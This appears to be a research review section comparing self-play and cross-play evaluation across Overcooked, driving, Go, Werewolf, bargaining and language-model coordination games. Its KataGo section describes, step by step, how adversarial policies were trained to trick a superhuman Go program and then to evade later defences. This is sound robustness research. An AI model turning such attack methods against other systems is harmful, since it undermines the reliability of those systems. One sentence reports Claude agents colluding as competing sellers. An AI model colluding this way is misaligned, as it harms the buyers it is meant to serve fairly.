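An agent can learn to continue from kitchen states that unfamiliar agents produced, but it still trains only with copies of itself. If cross-play improves, unfamiliar states were probably a cause of the failures. Conventions may explain any gap that remains.

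| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play score | Ordinary: cross-play score | Added states: self-play score | Added states: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap. That is clearly true in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears. In Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, partly because the added states also raised the self-play score. The new cross-play score is only 16 points below what the ordinary agents earned with their own copies.

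Some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring probably comes from conventions. The kitchen is a loop, and two cooks who walk around it in opposite directions get in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents usually stuck to one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

All ten agents drew their starting states from the same pool, which may have made their habits more alike and weakens the experiment as a diagnosis. Training from such a pool also isn't a practical remedy for most developers, because filling it requires games with the unfamiliar partners the agent is supposed to be ready for.

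The two kitchens with almost no gap show that cross-play between separate training runs can miss failures. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw agents wait beside the wrong pot. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published, with plates left on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. These kitchens probably have few high-scoring ways to play, so well-trained agents rarely surprise each other, but people can still surprise them.

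#### Kitchens that require coordination

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination, and built a second version. Cooks now see only the squares near them. There are several recipes, and only a cook close to an indicator can see which one to make. Delivering the wrong soup costs points. The new kitchens come in three types:

- In *Grounded Coordination*, a cook can pay a small cost to press a button that reveals the recipe.
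- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code during the game.
- In *Demo Cook*, they have neither. The informed cook can put a correct ingredient in the pot and rely on the other to understand.

The scores below are for the simpler kitchen of each type.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play score | Ordinary: cross-play score | Added states: self-play score | Added states: cross-play score |
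|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to stand for a recipe. An agent can know how to cook from any state of the kitchen and still not know which recipe an unfamiliar partner means by an onion, so added states left gaps of more than 170 points in the first two kitchens. In Demo Cook, the added states closed over half the gap, so even a kitchen designed around communication partly tested how many states the agents had covered. Other methods didn't solve the problem either. Other-play had cross-play scores of 4, −3 and 47 in the three kitchens, and Fictitious Co-Play had scores of 46, 6 and 1.

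The causes are harder to separate here than in the original game, because these agents have memory and a state from the pool comes without the moves that led to it. An agent could be familiar with the state of a kitchen but not with the history behind it, and then the experiment would understate how much coverage matters.

### Varying the kitchen or the partner's path

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, took up the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote programs that can generate billions of solvable cooperation problems, and trained agents across them with a single partner. An agent that constantly trains in new kitchens can't rely on memorising one route or always using the same pot. Agents trained this way outperformed competing methods when they worked with people.

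Varied environments don't remove every convention, though. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with two goals, in which two agents earn a reward only if they both stand on the same one. Agents trained across many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. As in the lever game, both agents must make the same choice, and moving the goals doesn't determine which one.

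Zhang and colleagues therefore combined varied environments with varied partners. They trained a group of agents across many environments, saved earlier versions of each, and then trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. Agents trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as this one when both the partner and the goal positions were new. In a study with 73 people, agents trained with the combined method also earned the highest average score in two Overcooked kitchens they had not trained in.

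Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, keep the kitchen the same and vary the partner's path through it. Their method trains partners that lose points for coming close to certain states:

partner's reward = normal reward − α · Σ 1 / (distance to blocked state + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty, the sum runs over the blocked states, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns a detour that depends on which states are blocked. The main agent earns the normal reward and trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, without being told which states they avoid. If blocking a state ruins the partner's score, as blocking plate pickup would, the method chooses that state less often as training goes on.

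Kang and colleagues compared the methods in four kitchens. Each cell gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
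| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

State blocking has the highest cross-play score in every kitchen, but it doesn't always have the smallest gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In Counter Circuit, it scores 78 points lower with unfamiliar partners than with itself, while Fictitious Co-Play scores slightly higher with unfamiliar partners. A developer who chose the method with the smaller gap would get 107 points in cross-play instead of 168.

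Much of the gain came from the blocked partners. Without them, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. In a study with 40 people, state blocking did best in all five original kitchens and led to the fewest collisions per delivery.

State blocking also worked in a task that looks like a pure problem of conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with themselves but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score only to 236, while state blocking raised it to 957. All the agents can see each other, so an agent that has met enough different partners can presumably watch where the others are going and take the remaining goal. Wider experience can make a fixed convention unnecessary in a game like this, but not in the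 lever game, where the players choose without seeing each other.

The comparison favours state blocking in one respect, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment. Cross-environment training used 100 times as many training steps, but it is meant to teach a broader skill than playing well in one kitchen.

Scores from different studies also shouldn't be ranked together. In Forced Coordination, ordinary agents scored about the same with themselves in Kang and colleagues' study (200) as in Gessler and colleagues' (199), but their cross-play scores were 10 and 138, respectively.

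### Driving agents with almost no gap

The five driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. For the main experiment, the researchers trained a network to imitate human drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore through self-play on simulated Singapore roads. They compared the agents at 19 stages of this training. In self-play, between 87.3% and 94.3% of cars reached their goals. When different agents drove together, the share was always within 0.3 percentage points of the corresponding self-play figure.

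The researchers credit the human driving data. Each run begins with a policy that imitates people, and training penalises the agent for giving up actions that this policy makes likely. Runs that begin with the same strong lead should mostly amplify it, whereas runs in the lever game amplify different accidental leads.

Another possible explanation is that the cars had few occasions to affect each other. The typical test scene contained three vehicles, about half of which were moving. The typical distance between a vehicle and its nearest neighbour was 27 metres in the tests and 124 metres in training. The map also gives the direction of traffic, so the agents didn't have to settle among themselves which side of the road to use.

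The failures are further evidence of this. Before self-play, the imitating policy failed in 57.7% of its Singapore drives. It left the road in 36.0% of drives and hit another vehicle in only 3.9%. So the agents mainly had to learn to follow unfamiliar roads. A car whose success depends mostly on the road will do about equally well beside any partner, whether or not the two share habits.

We can't tell from the cross-play results which explanation matters more, because all the agents had both the human data and the light traffic. The researchers also trained agents from scratch, without human data. These reached their goals about 99% of the time but drove less like people. Pairing agents from separate runs of that training would show whether the gap stays closed without the human data. To test the role of light traffic, the original agents could be paired in dense traffic.

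The agents reached their goals less often when the other vehicles replayed the recorded routes of human drivers, although they still did much better than the policy they had started from. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to merge and give way in ways that depend on the other car responding, which a recorded car can't do. Real drivers would often brake for a merging car, so the replay is probably harder than real traffic. But the agents had never encountered an unresponsive driver in self-play, and testing them against each other couldn't reveal this weakness.

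## Competition and bargaining between different agents

Testing agents against copies of themselves at least shows whether they can do a task such as cooking or driving together. In a purely competitive game, the self-play score doesn't show even this. One copy's gains are another's losses, so their average score is the same however well they play.

Suppose two players always divide a fixed total c, and the tester averages each agent's score over both seats. Whatever one player doesn't get goes to the other, so M(A,B) + M(B,A) = c for any two agents A and B. If B is a copy of A, this becomes 2 · M(A,A) = c, and therefore

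M(A,A) = c/2

When n copies of an agent play a game whose payoffs always sum to c, their average score is c/n, however well the agent plays. A Go program that places stones at random and the strongest Go program in the world both win half their games against their own copies.

The error of the test is then c/2 − V(A). The test underestimates every agent that would earn more than c/2 in the mixed population and overestimates every agent that would earn less. If all the agents draw their opponents from the same population, the errors average to zero, because whatever one agent earns above c/2 comes from the others.

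The self-play score also gives no information about *exploitability*, which is how much more an opponent can earn by playing a best response than it would earn if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a win, a player who always chooses rock scores 0.5 against a copy, as does a player who chooses at random. An opponent who always chooses paper beats the rock player every time but averages only 0.5 against the random player.

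### Where self-play training gives a guarantee

Copies can't test an agent in a two-player game whose payoffs always sum to a fixed total c, but they can train it well. Suppose self-play training ends in a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. One player uses strategy x and earns v, while the other uses y and earns c − v. If some strategy could hold x below v, the player using y would earn more by switching to it, which the equilibrium rules out. So x earns at least v against every opponent, including those it never met in training.

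Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs are also interchangeable. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same v. If x comes from one run and y′ from another, x earns at least v and y′ earns at least c − v. These minimums add up to c, the total payoff, so each strategy earns exactly its minimum. In the lever game, by contrast, two agents that played perfectly with their own copies usually earned nothing together.

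Some training methods are known to approach an equilibrium by reducing a player's *regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned on average by using the best single strategy throughout. In a two-player game where the payoffs add up to a fixed total, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium as both players' regret falls to zero.

The guarantee only sets a minimum score. Against an opponent who always chooses rock, the random player still scores 0.5, although always choosing paper would score 1. A test against copies also can't confirm that training has reached an equilibrium, since the score is c/2 whether or not it has.

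### More players or shared interests

The argument for the guarantee depends on the fixed total payoff, which makes any loss for the agent a gain for its opponent. Where players share interests, or in a social dilemma, an opponent's choice can hurt the agent without helping the opponent. The argument also requires a single opponent, because two opponents may both gain by switching strategies together even when neither would gain by switching alone.

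*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) illustrates this with a game for a bystander and two rivals. Each rival attacks either the other rival or the bystander, who can defend or relax. A successful attack moves one unit from the target to the attacker. Attacks on the bystander succeed only if the bystander relaxes, and attacks on a rival succeed only if that rival is attacking the bystander.

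Suppose the rivals attack each other and the bystander relaxes. Everyone earns 0, and nobody gains by switching alone. A rival who attacked the bystander instead would win one unit but lose one to the other rival. Self-play training could therefore stop at these strategies. If the trained bystander then meets two new rivals who both attack it, it loses 2 and they earn 1 each. Defending would have earned the bystander the same in training and lost nothing against the new rivals.

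MacQueen and Wright prove that an agent's loss stays small in games that meet two conditions:

- The game nearly splits into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, each with a fixed total. A player uses the same strategy against every opponent and adds up the results. Let δ be the largest difference between a player's real payoff and this sum.
- An equilibrium of the whole game, or a close approximation to one, is also nearly an equilibrium between each pair. Let γ be the most that a player could gain within any one pair by switching.

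If n players take part, new opponents can push an agent's payoff below its training payoff by at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

The agent can lose up to γ to each of its n − 1 opponents, plus 2δ, because the error δ applies once to the payoff in training and once to the payoff with the new opponents. The game with the bystander splits perfectly, so δ is 0. But a rival could gain one unit from the bystander if the other rival were absent, so γ is 1. The bound is therefore 2, which equals the bystander's loss.

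For opponents that also learned by self-play, the conditions need to hold only for the strategies that self-play produces. MacQueen and Wright tested this in three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two betting rounds. They ran self-play training 900 times from random starting points, in 30 groups of 30, and used a program to search for the best way to split the game into two-player games for each group. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the largest losses that the agents in a group inflicted on each other.

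The researchers conjecture that Texas hold 'em has a similar structure. That would explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at tables with several players, even though no theorem guaranteed it. The Leduc evidence is limited, though, because all the strategies came from one algorithm, and even the two most different strategies in a group led to largely the same mix of hands and outcomes.

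A small version of Hanabi falls outside the conditions. One player sees which of two hands was dealt and sends one of two signals. The other two players then each choose an action, and all three earn 1 if both actions match the hand and 0 otherwise. Across 30 self-play runs, some agents learned one meaning for the signals and others learned the opposite, so an agent that earned 1 in training could earn almost nothing with partners from another run. The closest split the program found gave every player 0.5 in every outcome. That makes γ about 0 and δ 0.5, so the bound is 1, equal to the maximum payoff.

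### KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it

Go has two players and one winner, so the guarantee would cover a Go program that had reached an equilibrium. No program has, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play.

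KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it considers. They estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. Their attack worked as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo, so that it no longer learns, and let a new network play against it. The new network starts from random settings and learns only from its own moves.
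2. When the new network looks ahead, let it consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker wins often enough, move on to a later version or allow KataGo more search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

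The researchers repeated the attack against the protected program and got a more serious result. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

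The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but people can learn its strategy for beating KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Self-play training probably left KataGo open to ring attacks because two copies of it misjudge rings in the same way, so neither punishes the other's mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call self-play a likely cause after testing the main alternative, that the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. *Vision transformer*, a web page on the same project, describes a Go program that used a different kind of network and was just short of superhuman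 strength, and ring attacks beat it too.

#### Defences since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks and found a second weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

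Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how well ring attacks did against each defence. One figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on FAR.AI's website, and the last figure from the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*.

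| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 network | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | New | 65,536 | 27% |
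| May 2024 network | New | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Most attackers now need KataGo to search less in order to win, and the nine-round version usually beat every attacker it had trained against. But it learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which human players grasp easily. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether current versions of KataGo still have the weakness.

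KataGo's score against copies of itself stayed at 50% throughout. Cross-play with ordinary opponents would not have revealed the problem either, because KataGo beats nearly all of them. An average over today's opponents is also a poor predictor of future results when opponents can choose how to play. Once the attack was public, people used it against KataGo and four other Go programs. In terms of the payoff table, the shares w(j) shift towards opponents that beat the agent. A developer who expects hostile opponents therefore needs to know the lowest score in the agent's row as well as the average, and finding that score requires training an opponent to beat the agent.

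### Werewolf against copies and against other models

Language models' scores against different opponents can differ just as sharply from their self-play scores, even when no one has trained an opponent to beat them. In *SocialGym*, the Werewolf games have six players, two of them werewolves. The werewolves kill at night, and by day all the survivors talk and vote on whom to remove. The villagers win by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as surviving villagers.

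GPT-5-mini's werewolves did much better against other models (89%) than against copies (37%) because most of the other models' villagers were worse at identifying werewolves. GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their day votes for a werewolf, the highest share of the ten models. GPT-4o came close with 76%, but the four smallest models did no better than chance, about 40%.

GPT-5-mini also won 96% of its games as the villagers against other models' werewolves. Averaged over both sides, it won about 93% of its games against other models. Its average against copies of itself is fixed at 50%, which underestimated its win rate against these opponents by about 43 percentage points. Seven of the nine opponents were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the difference would be smaller against stronger opponents.

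The game's balance also affects the 37%. If everyone played at random, the werewolves would have the advantage. GPT-5-mini's villagers more than overcame this advantage, but Gemma3-12B's did not, and its werewolves won 90% of games against copies of itself. Of the ten models, GPT-5-mini had the lowest werewolf win rate against copies of itself, so a tester who ranked werewolves by that rate would have put it last.

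Much of the villagers' skill lies in conversation. One of them, the Seer, can learn whether another player is a werewolf and has to convince the rest. When the researchers removed the discussion, the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers against other models fell from 96% to 30%. When the researchers replaced the discussion with time for each player to reason in private, the villagers won 22% of games.

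Copies are more useful in a competitive game when the tester changes only one side. *SocialGym* had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide after ten games against copies, then gave the guide to one side at a time. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67% and the villagers' from 63% to 72%, which raised the average from 50% to about 70%. When both sides are the same agent, the two win rates add up to 100%, so the average stays at 50% however well the agent plays. Giving only one side the guide removed that constraint. The result shows that the guide helped against the unmodified model, but not that it would help against other agents.

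### Bargaining between unequal models

In most bargaining the total payoff isn't fixed, because the parties may fail to agree and both lose out. If two copies of an agent earn a total of T, each earns T/2 on average. A test against copies can therefore show how much value an agent creates with a copy of itself, but not how well it would do when dividing that value with a different agent.

In one *SocialGym* game, the players' only task is to divide tokens. Two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and if the other player rejects a split, neither gets anything from that round. After ten rounds, the player with more tokens wins. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model across all the competitive games, won 56% of its bargaining games, while GPT-4o won 76%. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, and GPT-4o accepted 22%. Accepting such an offer earns a few tokens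 but gives the other player more. That would suit a customer who cares only about their own tokens, but it puts a player at a disadvantage in this game.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants bribe a sheriff to let their bags pass. Bags that came with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of them and accepted the bribe for the rest, although a successful smuggler gained more than the sheriff did. Qwen3-1.7B, the lowest-rated model overall, inspected 84% and came first in the game. GPT-5-mini got the best terms in Bohnanza, a card-trading game for four players. It was much better at obtaining cards it could use and ended with an average of 2.07 coins, compared with 1.22 for the next-best model.

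Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how agents bargain over real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on the company's Slack. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

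The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

The stronger model got better terms. In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent (p = .001). Opus agents also did better on price:

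- As sellers, they got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku agents did (p = .030).
- As buyers, they paid $2.45 less (p = .015).

The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth 12% to 13% of a typical sale. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Opus agents were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Anthropic warns that the price differences may partly reflect Opus agents finding better opportunities, because the experiment did not assign buyers to sellers at random.

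The all-Opus markets could not have revealed this advantage, because every extra dollar an Opus seller earned came from an Opus buyer. They were still informative about whether agents can find each other and close deals. But prices in such markets can be misleading, since copies acting as competing sellers may collude, as Claude agents did in a later Anthropic experiment.

Haiku users did worse than Opus users in the mixed markets. Anthropic ran no all-Haiku market, so we can't calculate how much a test against copies would have overestimated Haiku users' results.

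Anthropic describes its findings as similar to those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) on model size and negotiation. It found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did so got about $6 more, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

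People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A provider whose agent bargains badly with stronger models may therefore not learn about the problem from its customers.

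## Language-model teams built from one model or several

The Hanabi and Overcooked agents developed their conventions over many games with their own copies. A language model usually starts a game without such practice and works out what to do from rules written in ordinary language, so it has had no chance to develop private conventions for that game.

Language models bring habits from their training text, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. They can also use the meaning of words. A reinforcement-learning agent usually receives a row of levers as a row of numbers, but a language model can pick out the lever labelled "big red arrow" and predict that its partner will pick it out too.

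Language models that read a game's rules can also find strategies that trial and error misses. In one game that Hayler and colleagues use, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger below Alice, and only Alice can see which. The pair earns a small reward if she jumps and Bob releases the trampoline. Jumping makes no sense above a tiger, so if Bob sees her jump, he can conclude that pulling the lever is safe. Common training methods usually miss this strategy because neither player gains anything from their part of it unless the other already does theirs. Several language models worked it out from the rules.

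### The Cat and Dog game

In the Cat and Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to name it. Alice moves first and has four options:

- remove the wall, which shows Bob the animal but costs the pair 5 points;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free;
- leave the light off, also for free;
- end the game and take 1 point.

Bob can then guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or take a sure 0.5.

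Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light can earn 10, but only if both players give it the same meaning. If p is the probability that they do, and Bob guesses, signalling earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

on average. This is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. Strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so p is about 50%, and Alice should remove the wall. If she signals anyway, Bob should take the 0.5 unless he is more than 52.5% sure of her meaning.

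Hayler and colleagues told the models how the pairings worked and asked them to aim for a high score with independent partners. Many still used the light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat. In one game, it wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning had an inherent advantage and that removing the wall was very safe, but it still tried for the 10 points. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that a light naturally meant a dog and guessed wrong, without having considered the guaranteed 0.5 points.

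Some models didn't have a usable code. The researchers put each model in the same position 100 times and recorded its choices. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for playing with a stranger. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they took the 0.5 when Alice signalled.

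Copies of a language model can fail together in a way that copies of a self-play agent rarely do. Self-play training fits an agent's play as Alice to its play as Bob, but nothing had done this for Grok 4.1 Fast. It averaged −0.75 with itself, and 53% of its games ended in a loss or a score of zero, compared with 4.50 and 9% for GPT-5.2. A test against copies would have exposed Grok's problem but made Gemini 3 Pro look good, because Gemini's copies agree on what the light means.

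A new version of a model can behave quite differently as a partner. In a later round, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice and so earned 5 with every partner. Across the four models in that round, same-model pairs averaged 4.5 and mixed pairs averaged 2.9. Each pairing played only five games, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### Programs written before the game

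The models described so far, which Hayler and colleagues call *text agents*, choose each move during the game. A *code agent* is a model that writes a program in advance, with instructions for both roles. The researchers had each of five models write six programs per game and let the programs play 100 games per pairing.

In the table, the safe option is what a pair can earn without relying on a convention. The repeated game is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with levers instead of animals. In the scrambled version, Alice presses buttons without knowing which signal each one shows Bob.

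| Game | Safe option | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Repeated game | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Repeated game, scrambled | 50 | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In Cat and Dog, every model's programs averaged at least 9.17 when paired with themselves, but no model's programs averaged more than 1.20 with programs from other models. A developer who looked only at the self-play scores would have judged all five agents excellent.

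Even programs written by the same model could score badly together. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 with copies of themselves but −7.50 with other programs by the same model. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other and −1.63 with those of other models. The same-model figures are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

Most of the programs relied on some kind of ordering. Many put cat before dog and on before off, so they turned the light on for a cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, so off meant a cat. Strict alphabetical order would also put "off" first. In German, alphabetical order would reverse the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two programs that follow the same rule could disagree if their developers wrote the instructions in different languages.

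Hayler and colleagues found that the code agents were more likely than the text agents to rely on brittle conventions like these, although they caution that the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable. A program also can't change its strategy during the game unless its author planned for the situation.

### How wording helps and misleads

In the two versions of Tiny Hanabi, the same habit helps in one and does harm in the other. Each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses action A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before acting. If the first player chooses B, the pair can guarantee 8 points. To earn 10, the first player has to show which card it holds by choosing A or C.

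In the symmetric version, the pair can use either code. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, because this follows alphabetical and numerical order, and programs from different models averaged 9.53. Methods such as off-belief learning can't use the names of the actions and would get only 8.

In the original version, only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. The average across models fell to 6.48, less than the 8 they could have taken by ignoring both clues.

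Language models can clash in this way even when they all understand the clues. In another game, two players have to choose the same lever. One lever gives a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow next to it. Either lever works if both players choose it. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

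Rewording Cat and Dog also changed how the models played, though it should have made no difference because the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B removed it less often and more often ended the game for 1 point, and a German translation strengthened that tendency.

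Text agents made better use of meaning in Hint-Guess, a game with no fixed code to agree on. Each player has a few cards with two features, such as a letter and a number. One of the guesser's cards is the target, and the hinter has to point it out by showing one of their own cards. This is easy if the hinter has a card identical to the target. In a harder case, the guesser has to consider what the hinter didn't show. If the hinter has a card identical to one of the guesser's but shows a card that resembles none of them, the guesser can infer that the matching card isn't the target, because otherwise the hinter would have shown the identical one.

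People average about 0.75 correct guesses per game in Hint-Guess, and the text agents matched them. Four recent models, tested on 12 games per case, always gave the hint a person would choose in the simpler cases and did so 94% of the time in the hardest. Code agents did poorly because their programs resorted to sorting the cards or counting positions.

### Capability and reasoning effort

More capable models didn't reliably do better in Cat and Dog. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time as Alice, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11% of trials. The table shows how often three recent models removed the wall at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model can think before it answers.

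| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, Grok 4.5 somewhat and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. It seems to have hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the smaller models were more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would share. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores at the three settings (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) differ too little, given the spread of results, to establish a trend.

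The game is easy for an agent that checks whether its partner has any reason to interpret the light the same way. Extra reasoning helps if it leads the model to make that check, but it can also produce a better argument for a convention the model already tends to choose. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one model, or one effort setting, will hold for another.

### Shared written rules

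Other-play and off-belief learning require developers to agree on a way of training. Hayler and colleagues propose a simpler approach for language models, in which every developer adds a short text called a *coordination-friendly definition* to their agent's instructions. Their handwritten version instructs the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It has the agent check whether a different but equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether the two players could swap the roles that the plan gives them.

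With these rules, text agents reached or came close to the guaranteed 5 points in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini averaged between 4.47 and 4.92, depending on its reasoning effort, and all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good cooperation in three other games didn't have this effect. The rules would work in this game even if only Alice followed them, because any competent Bob can name an animal he can see.

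The results in other games were mixed. The table gives each text agent's average score with itself, without and then with the rules.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 / 5.00 | 4.50 / 5.00 |
| Repeated game | 95.8 / 50.0 | 82.7 / 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 / 8.22 | 8.92 / 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 7.80 / 7.78 | 7.88 / 7.20 |

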